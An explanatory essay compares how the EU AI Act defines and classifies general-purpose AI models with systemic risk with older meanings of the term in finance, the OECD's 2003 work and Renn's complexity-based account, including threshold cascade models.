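# Systemic risk in risk-governance scholarship and in the EU AI Act

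## What the AI Act calls a systemic risk

"Systemic risk" has at least two established uses. In the study of risk governance (the institutions, rules and processes by which a society identifies, judges and handles risks), it usually refers to a risk that arises from, or spreads through, the connections in a system and can make the system itself fail. For example, a power cut can stop the water pumps, which in turn can shut down hospitals. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, uses the term for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It also gives those models the legal status of "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

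The AI Act's use of "systemic risk" is puzzling because in risk-governance scholarship the term describes failures that spread through connected systems and involve many parties, while the Act applies it to a single product before anything has failed. The drafters may have adopted the term without its meaning, or they may have adapted the meaning to something a regulator can enforce. Deciding between these readings requires the exact wording of the law, parts of which are easy to misread.

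### Models, systems and risk

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use, and sets rules according to their purpose. It bans some uses, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as border control, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and places no duties on most other systems. A model is a component inside such a product. According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks and fit into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. As a rough test, the Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images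 or video.

The Commission proposed the Act almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) recounts how legislators added general-purpose models, and systemic risk with them, to a draft already under negotiation. That draft followed the pattern of EU product safety law, and its general definition of risk could apply to a household appliance as well as to a chatbot. Article 3(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk by combining how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers often multiply the two, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1,000 counts the same as the certain loss of €1, but the Act doesn't specify a formula. The definition also doesn't mention connections between things, so anything systemic about the Act's "systemic risk" has to come from Article 3(65).

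### Article 3(65), clause by clause

Article 3(65) is a single sentence with four parts. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The bar is relative, with no fixed skill or score. It rises whenever a company releases a better model, so on the wording alone an older model could drop below it without any change in its abilities. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission likewise expects the set of models to change with the state of the art and perhaps with society's adaptation to it. The word "specific" is more troublesome. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that less capable models can also cause large-scale manipulation and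 discrimination.

The definition also requires "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's single market, but the Act gives no figure for "significant". Strictly, a combination of probability and severity cannot have an impact on a market, so the phrase must refer to the harm or to the models. The reference to the market also looks odd in a definition that goes on to list health and rights, but it probably reflects the EU's legal powers. Laws of this kind rest largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits common rules for the sake of the single market.

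That impact can come from the models' reach, roughly how widely people and firms use them, or from negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on any of five interests: society as a whole, fundamental rights, public security, safety and public health. Foreseeable effects are enough, even if none has yet occurred. Reach is a separate ground, and the words about it don't mention harm, so harm is required there only because Article 3(2) defines "risk" in terms of it.

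The Act's examples are in its recitals, the non-binding paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. According to the recital, systemic risk in the Act's sense grows with a model's capabilities and reach. The recital's last example, an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting as much as an entire city, comes closest to what risk scholars mean by the term.

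The definition ends by requiring that the effects be ones "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's provider, through the firms that build products on the model, to the firms that use those products. Suppose a bank, a hospital and an employment agency each buy software from a different supplier, and all three products run on the same model. If the model gives worse advice about women than about men, the flaw reaches the customers of all three. The Act defines neither "at scale" nor "value chain", though it defines the "downstream provider" who builds a model into a system. The punctuation leaves some doubt about whether the clause applies only to the negative effects or also to impact through reach. On either reading, the spread need only be possible. Providers can find further criteria in the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July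 2025 by which they can show that they meet their duties.

### How a model enters the category

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and Article 51 sets the rule for classifying models as having it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

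Tests and benchmarks can establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model is also presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, this total includes all computation meant to improve the model before release: the main training run, the generation of artificial training data, and later fine-tuning. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 on artificial data and 10^24 on fine-tuning would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.05 × 10^25, even though no single stage exceeds it.

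The 10^25 threshold is the total number of operations used to train a model, though some commentary wrongly treats it as a speed in operations per second. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 operations a second reaches that total in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster a tenth as fast needs almost four months, and the resulting model falls under the same presumption.

Recital 111 describes training computation as one of several approximations of a model's capabilities, and notes that their full extent may become known only after release. Developers can, however, count the operations before release. The Commission's questions and answers add that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. Few firms could spend that much when legislators chose the number. The threshold was bound to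 become outdated as a measure of capability because better methods get more out of the same computation. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

A provider must notify the Commission that its model meets the condition, but it can contest the presumption at the same time by arguing that the model's particular characteristics take it out of the category. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines tie that argument to the model's capabilities. This suggests that having few users would do little to support a provider's case.

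The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must then take account of seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
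- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it has access to;
- its impact on the internal market through reach, which the Commission presumes at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

A model that exceeds 10^25 operations is placed in the systemic-risk category unless its provider can successfully argue against the classification. Passing 10,000 business users has a weaker effect. It establishes that the model has a high impact through its reach, but the Commission must still weigh this with six other considerations before deciding.

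When a model crosses the compute threshold, nobody has to establish the other elements of Article 3(65): a significant impact on the Union market, a threat to one of the five interests, or a path along the value chain. Recital 111 instead asserts that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", and if one accepts this, the other elements follow from capability. Carey points out that the classification is also binary, whereas the Act sorts AI systems into several grades. Hacker and colleagues worry that the category will include costly but little-used models and miss smaller ones that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. Designation under Annex XIII could catch some of the smaller models if the Commission uses it. Providers of classified models, including open-source ones, have extra duties under Article 55, chiefly to assess and reduce the risks.

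### The older financial meaning

Economists and financial lawyers used the term for decades before legislators applied it to AI. In a 2003 definition that Carey quotes, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott described systemic risk as the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to the failure of single components. They added that the evidence for it lies in "co-movements (correlations) among most or all parts". The standard example is the bank runs of the 1930s, in which local failures set off others across the financial system. A large bank can collapse without causing a systemic event if the rest of the system keeps working. Because this definition concerns how the parts move together, inspecting a single bank would not be enough to find the risk.

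The EU put its own definition of systemic risk into law in 2010, in the regulation that governs the European Systemic Risk Board, its watchdog for financial stability. As quoted by Hacker and colleagues, the regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with potentially "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". Article 3(65) of the AI Act clearly resembles this definition, since both link the risk to damage in the EU's market and to wider harm. But the 2010 text specifies the system whose disruption counts, while the Act specifies the source of the risk but not a particular system. It is uncertain how much legal weight the resemblance carries. Palumbo's *What makes a risk "systemic"?* reports that the EU's court rejected the analogy with finance when interpreting the same phrase in the Digital Services Act, the EU's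 law on online platforms. But that ruling does not settle what the phrase means in the AI Act. The Board has begun to apply its own concept to AI. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) says that defensive work by individual entities would not be enough and calls for a coordinated response from AI providers, software firms, banks and public authorities.

### The law in December 2026

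Legislators have since amended the Act but changed none of these provisions. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In Article 3, it rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company size. Points 2, 64 and 65 of that article are unchanged, as are Article 51 and Annex XIII. Its only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

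The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. The Commission, which alone supervises these models, has had the power to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers: the Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the corrective measures include restricting a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for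 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The compute threshold is the part most likely to change. In February the Commission made reviewing it a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not yet committed to a new number, despite calls for one from experts and EU governments. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the old figure. To replace it,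 the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that either the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months.

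## The OECD in 2003: risks to the systems society depends on

The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Two decades earlier, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum that then had thirty mostly wealthy member countries, defined it by what it damages. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) calls a risk systemic if it "affects the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. A car accident may devastate a family, but it is not a systemic risk because its effect on society stays isolated.

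The report resulted from a two-year project by the International Futures Programme, a unit that studies long-term trends and reports to the OECD's Secretary-General. Its staff designed the project in 1999 and 2000 and finished it at the end of 2002. It was the OECD's first study of this kind to cut across sectors. Representatives of 19 government departments and agencies, seven companies and three international organisations oversaw the work, which helps explain why the report is practical. The OECD offered its definitions as working terms that most specialists could accept, and did not try to standardise the vocabulary.

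### What counts as systemic

The OECD defines risk itself in nearly the same way as Article 3(2) of the Act. It then separates the hazard (the harmful event) from vulnerability (how much is exposed to that event and how badly it would suffer). If two towns face the same storm, the one whose only hospital lacks a backup generator is more vulnerable. Vulnerability makes a risk systemic here because the thing exposed is a system many people rely on.

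The report covers five clusters of systemic risks: natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety. It expressly excludes systemic risks to markets, especially financial markets, and threats to economic and political stability. The OECD still counts economic losses caused by a flood or an epidemic, because the exclusion concerns dangers that begin as threats to markets. Under the Act, by contrast, a risk must have an impact on the EU's market to be systemic.

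This is a wide definition. A single event that causes catastrophic damage to a power grid qualifies, even if the failure spreads no further, and the wording doesn't specify how much damage a system must suffer. Ortwin Renn, a German risk scholar who contributed a background paper to the project, later objected to defining systemic risk this way. The OECD's analysis is narrower than its definition. It focuses on how a disturbance grows, crosses boundaries and combines with other disturbances, and most of its explanations depend on connections between the parts of a system.

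The OECD argued that the problem was growing, citing estimates that the yearly financial cost of disasters rose from $2 billion in the 1960s to $70 billion in the 1990s. Natural disasters in the 1990s killed about 79,000 people a year and affected 200 million. But the OECD acknowledged that better observation explains part of the rise, and that natural disasters had generally killed more people in the early twentieth century. The figures also include disasters in which no vital system failed, so they cannot show that systemic risk in particular had increased.

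### Four forces and five issues

The OECD expected four forces to reshape these risks: demography, the environment, technology and socioeconomic change. The United Nations projected that the world's population would grow from 6 billion to more than 9 billion by 2050, mostly in the cities of developing countries. Of the 50 fastest-growing cities, 40 already lay in earthquake zones. Climate change would make extreme weather more frequent, while the loss of species would leave ecosystems less able to recover from shocks. New technologies could spread before anyone had thought through their consequences. Privatisation and deregulation were reducing direct state control, and competition favoured larger and more concentrated operations.

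These forces can reinforce one another. When people move to places without adequate housing or sanitation, they strain the local environment, which makes the next disaster worse. The disaster then disrupts basic services and drives more people to move. The OECD gave the example of the floods that killed 30,000 people in Venezuela in December 1999. It thought insurance, new technology and regulation could all counteract rising risk, so the rise was not inevitable.

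From these forces the OECD derived five issues for risk management:

- **Mobility and complexity.** As people, goods and information move more freely, a hazard has more ways to arise and spread.
- **Scale and concentration.** Megacities, dominant suppliers and uniform crops put more at stake in a single event.
- **Changing conditions and uncertainty.** Records of past floods or epidemics become a poorer guide to future ones.
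- **Shifting responsibilities.** After privatisation and regulatory reform, it may be unclear who has to keep a system safe.
- **Risk perception.** Public reaction can cause much of the final damage, so risk managers have to understand it.

### Connections, concentration and standard products

Satellites and mobile phones allow forecasters to warn people and rescuers to find them, but connectedness also gives accidents, diseases and attacks more ways to spread. According to the OECD, the cholera epidemic that killed about 11,000 people in Latin America in the early 1990s began with a ship carrying contaminated water from Asia. Damage to a computer or trade network is unlikely to reach every part of it, but can be devastating if it reaches a critical node, a point on which many others depend.

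Connections also make accidents harder to foresee. The OECD drew on *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents often result from several failures that designers had anticipated separately but never together. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten components to 4,950 among a hundred. After storms hit France in 1999, for example, repair crews took much longer to restore electricity because the transport network had also broken down.

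Concentration increases risk by removing the diversity that spreads it. The OECD compares a supertanker with several smaller tankers of the same total capacity and safety. Suppose one ship carries 400,000 tonnes of oil, or four ships carry 100,000 tonnes each, and every ship has a 1% chance of losing its cargo in a given year. The chance of losing all 400,000 tonnes in a year is 1% with one ship but one in 100 million with four, if their accidents are independent. The four ships are more likely to cause some spill (about 4% a year), but rescue services and insurers can cope with a small spill more easily. Multiplying probability by damage gives an average loss of 4,000 tonnes a year in both cases, which illustrates the OECD's warning that this common measure can hide important aspects of a risk.

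The calculation no longer holds if all four ships have the same faulty valve, because their accidents are then not independent. Standardised products create shared weaknesses of this kind. The OECD observed that connected computer networks are more vulnerable to a virus if they all use the same software, and it had similar concerns about off-the-shelf components and a lack of diversity among suppliers. A common flaw can also affect many users at once without spreading from one to the next, and researchers have since explored this possibility in experiments on shared AI models.

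One defence is to keep systems separate. Each of the 20 centres that managed long-distance air traffic in the United States could operate independently, so a security incident at one could not spread to another. But pressure was growing to link their computers for efficiency. The OECD found a similar conflict over safety spending in general, because the costs are immediate while the benefits may take years to appear.

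### What conventional risk assessment misses

Common methods of risk assessment handle these mechanisms poorly. According to the OECD, most models assume a more or less linear path from one well-identified source to one endpoint, such as from a chemical to a single illness. They also tend to treat the system as closed, and so neglect effects that occur outside it or much later. The OECD's short summary of the project, also titled *Emerging risks in the 21st Century* (2003), calls linear models "woefully inadequate" for complex phenomena and adds that damage to one system can have a domino effect on others.

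An earthquake in Taiwan shows what a closed model can miss. On 21 September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck near the town of ChiChi. The science park at Hsinchu, where 30 companies did a significant share of the world's semiconductor manufacturing, was 110 kilometres away. But the earthquake disrupted a distant transmission tower and a switching station, and the park lost power and closed for several days, at a cost of up to $100 million a day. Wholesalers began to hoard memory chips, and the OECD reports that the spot price rose more than fourfold. An assessor who studied only the shaking at Hsinchu would have overlooked the power lines, the hoarding and the computer makers further down the supply chain.

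Past records can also mislead. In January 1998 an ice storm left 100 millimetres of freezing rain in Quebec, where the estimated once-a-century level was 15 millimetres. Damage may grow out of proportion to the hazard. The OECD cites an estimate that a 10% increase in the speed of a 200 km/h wind can raise the damage by 150%.

The OECD still saw a use for conventional methods. Engineers can trace many of the ways a reactor might fail because it has clear boundaries and few outside connections. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, nuclear experts recognised that they had to extend their assessments beyond the reactor core to the whole plant and its surroundings, where they had to rely on simpler methods. For open systems, the OECD wanted assessors to combine disciplines, simulate future conditions and study what makes particular populations vulnerable. But more elaborate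 models would not remove the uncertainty. The OECD conceded that estimates of earthquake losses often remained highly uncertain even when based on detailed maps of soils and buildings.

### Mad cow disease, from cattle feed to public trust

One of the report's case studies traces bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, through several systems. Some scientists thought BSE began when cattle caught the agent that causes scrapie, a sheep disease. Others suspected that it arose randomly in cattle and spread through feed containing cattle remains. Infected beef then exposed people to the disease. On 20 March 1996, the British government announced that this beef had most likely caused ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder.

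The announcement did damage well beyond Britain. In a survey of German housewives, the share who said they did not eat beef rose from 9% in October 1994 to 13% in March 1996, just before the announcement, and to 32% by August. The share was already rising, so the survey cannot prove that the announcement caused the whole increase, but a jump of 19 percentage points in five months is hard to explain otherwise. The OECD put the total cost to the two economies at billions of euros, and attributed a large share of the costs of the crisis to public reaction rather than the disease itself.

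Governments had made matters worse. From 1988, Britain's agriculture ministry controlled almost all the infectious material that researchers needed, and it largely shut out scientists who stressed the danger to humans. German policymakers rejected calls for a monitoring programme because they believed Germany had no BSE. Both countries later created new food safety bodies. The case supports the OECD's argument that assessors must look beyond the original hazard. It fits the definition less well, because people in both countries could still buy food throughout the crisis. The clearest failure was the loss of confidence in the authorities responsible for food safety.

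### The recommendations

The OECD concluded that systemic risks demand "a systemic response", with closer coordination between the stages of risk management. To improve assessment, it recommended that natural scientists work with psychologists, sociologists and economists, and that governments keep scientific assessments separate from policy decisions. It also recommended that the people affected help define the problem from the start, and that governments compare risks across fields. Many countries tolerated radon gas in homes but were strongly averse to nuclear accidents, which suggested that they might get more safety for their money by spending it differently.

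The OECD's most distinctive proposal for prevention was to use public policy to protect diversity. It said that infrastructure planners should take into account the vulnerability that concentration creates, and that governments could use procurement and competition policy to support a wider range of suppliers. It also said that firms whose activities create risks should pay for the harm, and it encouraged industry to supplement official controls with self-regulation. Self-regulation is hard to reconcile with the OECD's own warning that competition can lead firms to cut safety budgets, so the proposal depends heavily on liability law to correct firms' incentives.

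When the science is uncertain, governments have to decide whether to wait for more evidence or impose restrictions first. Radiation protection is an example of waiting, since limits became stricter as evidence of harm accumulated. The American limit for workers was 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year before the Second World War and fell to 15 in 1948, and an international commission proposed 5 in 1959. Genetic engineers acted first in the 1970s, when they restricted their own experiments and then relaxed the rules in stages. Waiting can lead to deaths, while early restrictions can hold back useful products. The OECD advised governments to favour decisions they could later reverse, but did not prefer one approach in every case.

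Emergency management requires many organisations to act together, and they can hardly negotiate their roles after a disaster strikes. The OECD therefore advised them to agree on a leader in advance, hold regular joint exercises and improve existing arrangements before adding new layers. It also called for stronger international surveillance, since a disease that goes undetected in one country can spread to others.

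Recovery depends on keeping vital services running, restoring trust and paying for the losses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers an estimated $40 billion to $50 billion, when the global reinsurance market, which insures insurers, had about $125 billion of capital. The OECD proposed sharing such losses among insurers, capital markets and possibly governments. It also wanted independent investigators to look for organisational causes instead of scapegoats, so that risk managers could use the findings to revise their assessments and emergency plans.

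### How the concept changed after the financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made it harder to leave markets out of discussions of systemic risk. Jacobzone, Baubion and colleagues discuss the crisis in a later chapter by staff of the OECD and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. They write that it made clear the systemic nature of risks, which they describe as the potential for impacts to cascade through economic, social and ecological systems, and even to cause collapse. In their account, systemic risk is distinctive because it emerges from interactions among individual parts. The 2003 report had treated such interactions as part of the explanation, whereas the later chapter makes them part of the concept and includes finance again.

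The OECD also kept a category based on consequences, under the new name "critical risks". Its 2011 report *Future Global Shocks* dealt with these risks, which Jacobzone and colleagues define by their likelihood and by the national significance of the disruption they would cause. They include sudden events such as earthquakes and more gradual ones such as pandemics. Cascading effects often make a risk critical, but the definition does not require them. The OECD's advice also became more specific. In its 2019 framework for critical infrastructure, it calls on governments to study how systems depend on one another, exchange information with the companies that run them, and hold those companies accountable for their resilience. The framework is part of what the OECD calls a "whole of society" approach, in which businesses and citizens share responsibility with the state.

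Shared responsibility is hard to enforce in a complex network because it may be unclear who contributed to a failure. IIASA researchers explored one answer using a computer model of a financial network. They estimated how much each transaction added to the risk of the whole system and proposed a proportional tax. In the model, the tax could significantly reduce the risk of a future collapse by changing how institutions were connected. Such a calculation requires detailed knowledge of the network, but Jacobzone and colleagues caution that experts assessing cascading impacts often lack relevant data and historical experience.

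## Renn and the IRGC: risks that arise from how complex systems behave

The OECD's 2003 definition identifies systemic risks by what they damage. In *Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas et al., 2017), Ortwin Renn and three co-authors proposed identifying them by how the underlying systems behave. They call a risk conventional if companies, governments and researchers can reasonably estimate its damage and probability, and can deal with it through measures designed for that risk alone. Insurance and safety rules have been very effective against such risks. In Germany, for example, fatal accidents at work fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. The same methods have been much less effective against financial crises, climate change and pandemics, and Renn and his co-authors wanted a concept that would explain the difference.

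### Three definitions and their faults

Renn and colleagues call the OECD's definition "little more than a preliminary hint". It covers risks to the systems on which society depends, but does not specify how large the impact must be, how many people make up a society, or how heavily they must depend on the system. For example, a village of 300 people may rely entirely on one bridge. Whether a flood that threatens the bridge is a systemic risk depends on these points, and Renn and colleagues see no plausible way to settle them.

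Kaufman and Scott's definition, which refers to the breakdown of an entire system and the correlated movement of its parts, has a different fault in that it is too broad. It fits the death of an animal, whose organs fail together, and the burning of a match. It also fits the bankruptcy of a single firm, although economists adopted the concept of systemic risk to distinguish the failure of one bank from the failure of the banking system. The definition seems clear only to readers who already have the banking system in mind.

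In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board jointly defined systemic risk more narrowly, as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy". This definition covers the 2008 crisis, but it gives no test of what is serious and no way to tell beforehand whether an event could have such consequences. It also leaves the boundaries of the financial system undefined and separates financial risks from similar risks in other fields. The EU's 2010 definition for its Systemic Risk Board uses some of the same words, so much of this criticism also applies to it.

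### Four properties and an explanation

Instead of writing another one-sentence definition, Renn and colleagues start from cases that they take to be clear: the financial crisis, climate change, and international tensions that could lead to a third world war. They then look for what these cases share. The method owes something to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that the things we call games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. The authors identify four properties of systemic risks:

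- they are global;
- they are highly interconnected, which makes their causes complex;
- they are nonlinear, meaning that effects can be out of proportion to causes, often with unknown tipping points;
- they are stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part and more than one future is possible.

These properties describe systemic risks without explaining them. The authors explain the risks by how many individual actions and a few system-wide variables affect each other, while changes outside the system alter the conditions for both. In finance, the individual actions are loans, trades and withdrawals, and the system-wide variables include interest rates and inflation. Individual decisions help to produce the interest rate, which then influences later decisions. In calm periods, a handful of such variables is enough to describe the whole system.

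The model for this explanation comes from physics. A laser that receives little energy gives off a mixture of light waves, as a lamp does. Above a certain energy threshold, one wave grows, suppresses the others and brings the atoms into step with it, although nothing outside the laser directs them. Physicists call the energy supply a control parameter and the dominant wave an order parameter. In *Systemic Risks*, Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018) argue that similar patterns occur in chemical reactions, ant colonies, markets and political movements, even though the parts of these systems interact in completely different ways.

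They use an equation called the logistic map to show how a control parameter can change the character of a system. In it, x is the size of a population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and next year's value is r × x × (1 − x), where r is the control parameter, here a growth rate. With r = 2, the population settles at 0.5. With r = 3.2, it eventually alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. With r = 4, it becomes chaotic and small differences grow quickly, so populations that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are at about 0.04 and 0.62 ten years later. The equation has no random element, yet someone who had only watched the population while r was near 2 would have had no reason to expect either the alternation or the chaos.

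The sociologist Nicole Saam applied the same approach to people. She simulated the history of military coups in Thailand by giving each individual an attitude to democratic and military rule. In her model, the probability that someone changes their mind depends on what others think and on shared conditions, and the probability of regime change depends on the population's attitudes. The simulation produced stable periods interrupted by coups, as in Thailand's actual history. It could not predict when a particular coup would happen, and Renn and colleagues do not expect such models to make detailed predictions. They value them for comparing scenarios and finding out which conditions matter most.

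### Branching points and catastrophic futures

Slow changes outside a system can bring it to a bifurcation, a point at which several futures are possible and a small event can determine which one occurs. Renn and colleagues explain the 2008 financial crisis this way. Globalisation tied financial institutions more closely together and weakened national regulators' control over them. Private debt rose for decades, as inequality within countries increased demand for credit and governments supported its supply to avoid social tensions. Renn and colleagues found no comparable evidence that public debt, which some countries had blamed, contributed to the crisis. By 2008, chance events among individual institutions could determine the system's course, and the decisive one was the rapid series of dealings that ended in the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

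An analyst may be able to sketch a few of the futures that could follow from such a point, but cannot list them all and assign each a probability. Without that list, the standard calculation of probability times damage is impossible. This problem is more fundamental than a shortage of data, and it is the authors' main reason for distinguishing systemic risks from conventional ones.

According to Renn and colleagues, agents face a systemic risk if they believe that the possible futures at a global branching point include some that they consider catastrophic. A branching point alone is not a risk, since all the futures might be acceptable. Renn and colleagues use the example of coral reefs. Some people would accept a world without reefs in return for enough economic growth, while others would refuse however much growth they were offered. Economists call the refusal a lexicographic preference,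 because it ranks outcomes as a dictionary ranks words: a word beginning with A comes before one beginning with B, whatever letters follow. People may likewise treat some futures as undesirable but open to compromise, and others as catastrophes for which nothing could compensate.

After Lehman collapsed, officials feared a catastrophic failure of the whole financial system and took drastic measures to stabilise it. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, governments judged that catastrophe was possible in the longer term and began a coordinated effort to avoid it.

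On this account, whether a risk is systemic depends partly on who is judging. Lucas and colleagues accept this, citing a dictatorship or a Mafia racket, whose breakdown threatens some people and is an opportunity for others. The concept therefore doesn't imply that governments should preserve every existing system. Renn and colleagues add that some branching points are worth passing through, because the world economy cannot leave its environmentally destructive path without a major transition.

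### How one threshold can decide the outcome

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much can depend on a single part of a system. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, which people join once enough others have. Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009), in *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks*, apply the model to units that fail, such as banks or power stations.

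Suppose a system has 100 units with failure thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The unit with threshold 0 fails on its own, which brings down the unit with threshold 1. Those two failures bring down the unit with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have failed. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the unit with threshold 0 still fails, but every other unit needs at least two failures, so the cascade stops there. One unit fails instead of 100, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. An inspector who checked the units one at a time would find the two systems almost identical.

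*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule. A cascade reaches all N members of a group only if, for every whole number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L members have a threshold of L or less. The altered system fails this condition at L = 1, because only one unit has a threshold of 1 or less. The average threshold can be quite misleading. If all 100 units had a threshold of 1, each would be extremely fragile, but none would fail until something outside the system broke the first.

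Lorenz and colleagues measure systemic risk as the share of units that have failed when the cascade ends, which is 100% in the original system and 1% in the altered one. They also compare ways in which failure can spread. In their general model, each unit fails once its fragility reaches its fixed threshold, and every failure makes the neighbouring units more fragile by an amount that depends on the system. In some systems, a unit's fragility is the proportion of its neighbours that have failed, so having many neighbours protects it. In others, a failed unit divides its load equally among its neighbours, so a unit with many neighbours does little harm to each. In a small example network, they made the best-connected unit fail. All the other units then failed when fragility depended on the proportion of failed neighbours, but none did when the load was divided.

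High interconnection alone is therefore a poor indicator of how dangerous a system is. The result also qualifies Lucas and colleagues' claim that the basic patterns of behaviour do not depend crucially on how the parts interact. They acknowledge that quantitative predictions do depend on such details. The choice of which bank or power station to protect first also depends on them.

The 100-unit example is so sensitive partly because it assumes, unrealistically, that every unit acts exactly when its threshold is reached. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability of acting, 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group that has already acted, and a larger m means less randomness. With m = 0.2, a person with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of acting in the next round when only one person in 100 has acted, so the cascade can cross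 the gap that stopped it before. In their simulations, a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour removed most of the unpredictability in the group's behaviour. If banks or power stations behaved like this, cascades would be easier to forecast, but a gap in the thresholds would offer little protection against them.

### People and particles

Hochrainer-Stigler, Colon and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring, modeling, and managing systemic risk*, accept that tipping points and feedback occur in human systems as well as natural ones, but they object to treating systemic risk as a technical problem that the natural sciences can solve alone. A physicist can treat the atoms in a laser as interchangeable, but people make plans, change the rules and can be held responsible for what they do.

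One reason is that a single person's decision can determine the outcome and still be impossible to predict from the state of the system. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, three senior officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 considered launching nuclear torpedoes because they believed they were under attack. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, voted against it, which prevented the launch. Groups can be equally hard to model when their members no longer know what to expect of one another, because they may then suspend the rules that a model is based on. At Versailles on 4 August 1789, for example, collective uncertainty preceded the end of feudalism in France.

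They also object that words such as "contagion" and "toxic" assets make a financial crisis sound like a natural hazard, although people designed the products, took on the debts and could have foreseen some of the danger. An explanation that mentions only feedback and thresholds can leave out these people and their responsibility.

The critics still consider the models useful where circumstances tightly constrain behaviour. Engineers can simulate traffic as a fluid, for instance, because roads and traffic rules leave drivers few choices. Renn and colleagues had already called human wishes and beliefs a fundamental challenge for their approach and admitted that they didn't know how to include language in a formal model, so the two groups hold fairly similar views on what models can do. The point about responsibility is harder to accommodate, because the four properties and the physical analogy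 give no guidance on who should have acted differently.

### Complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity

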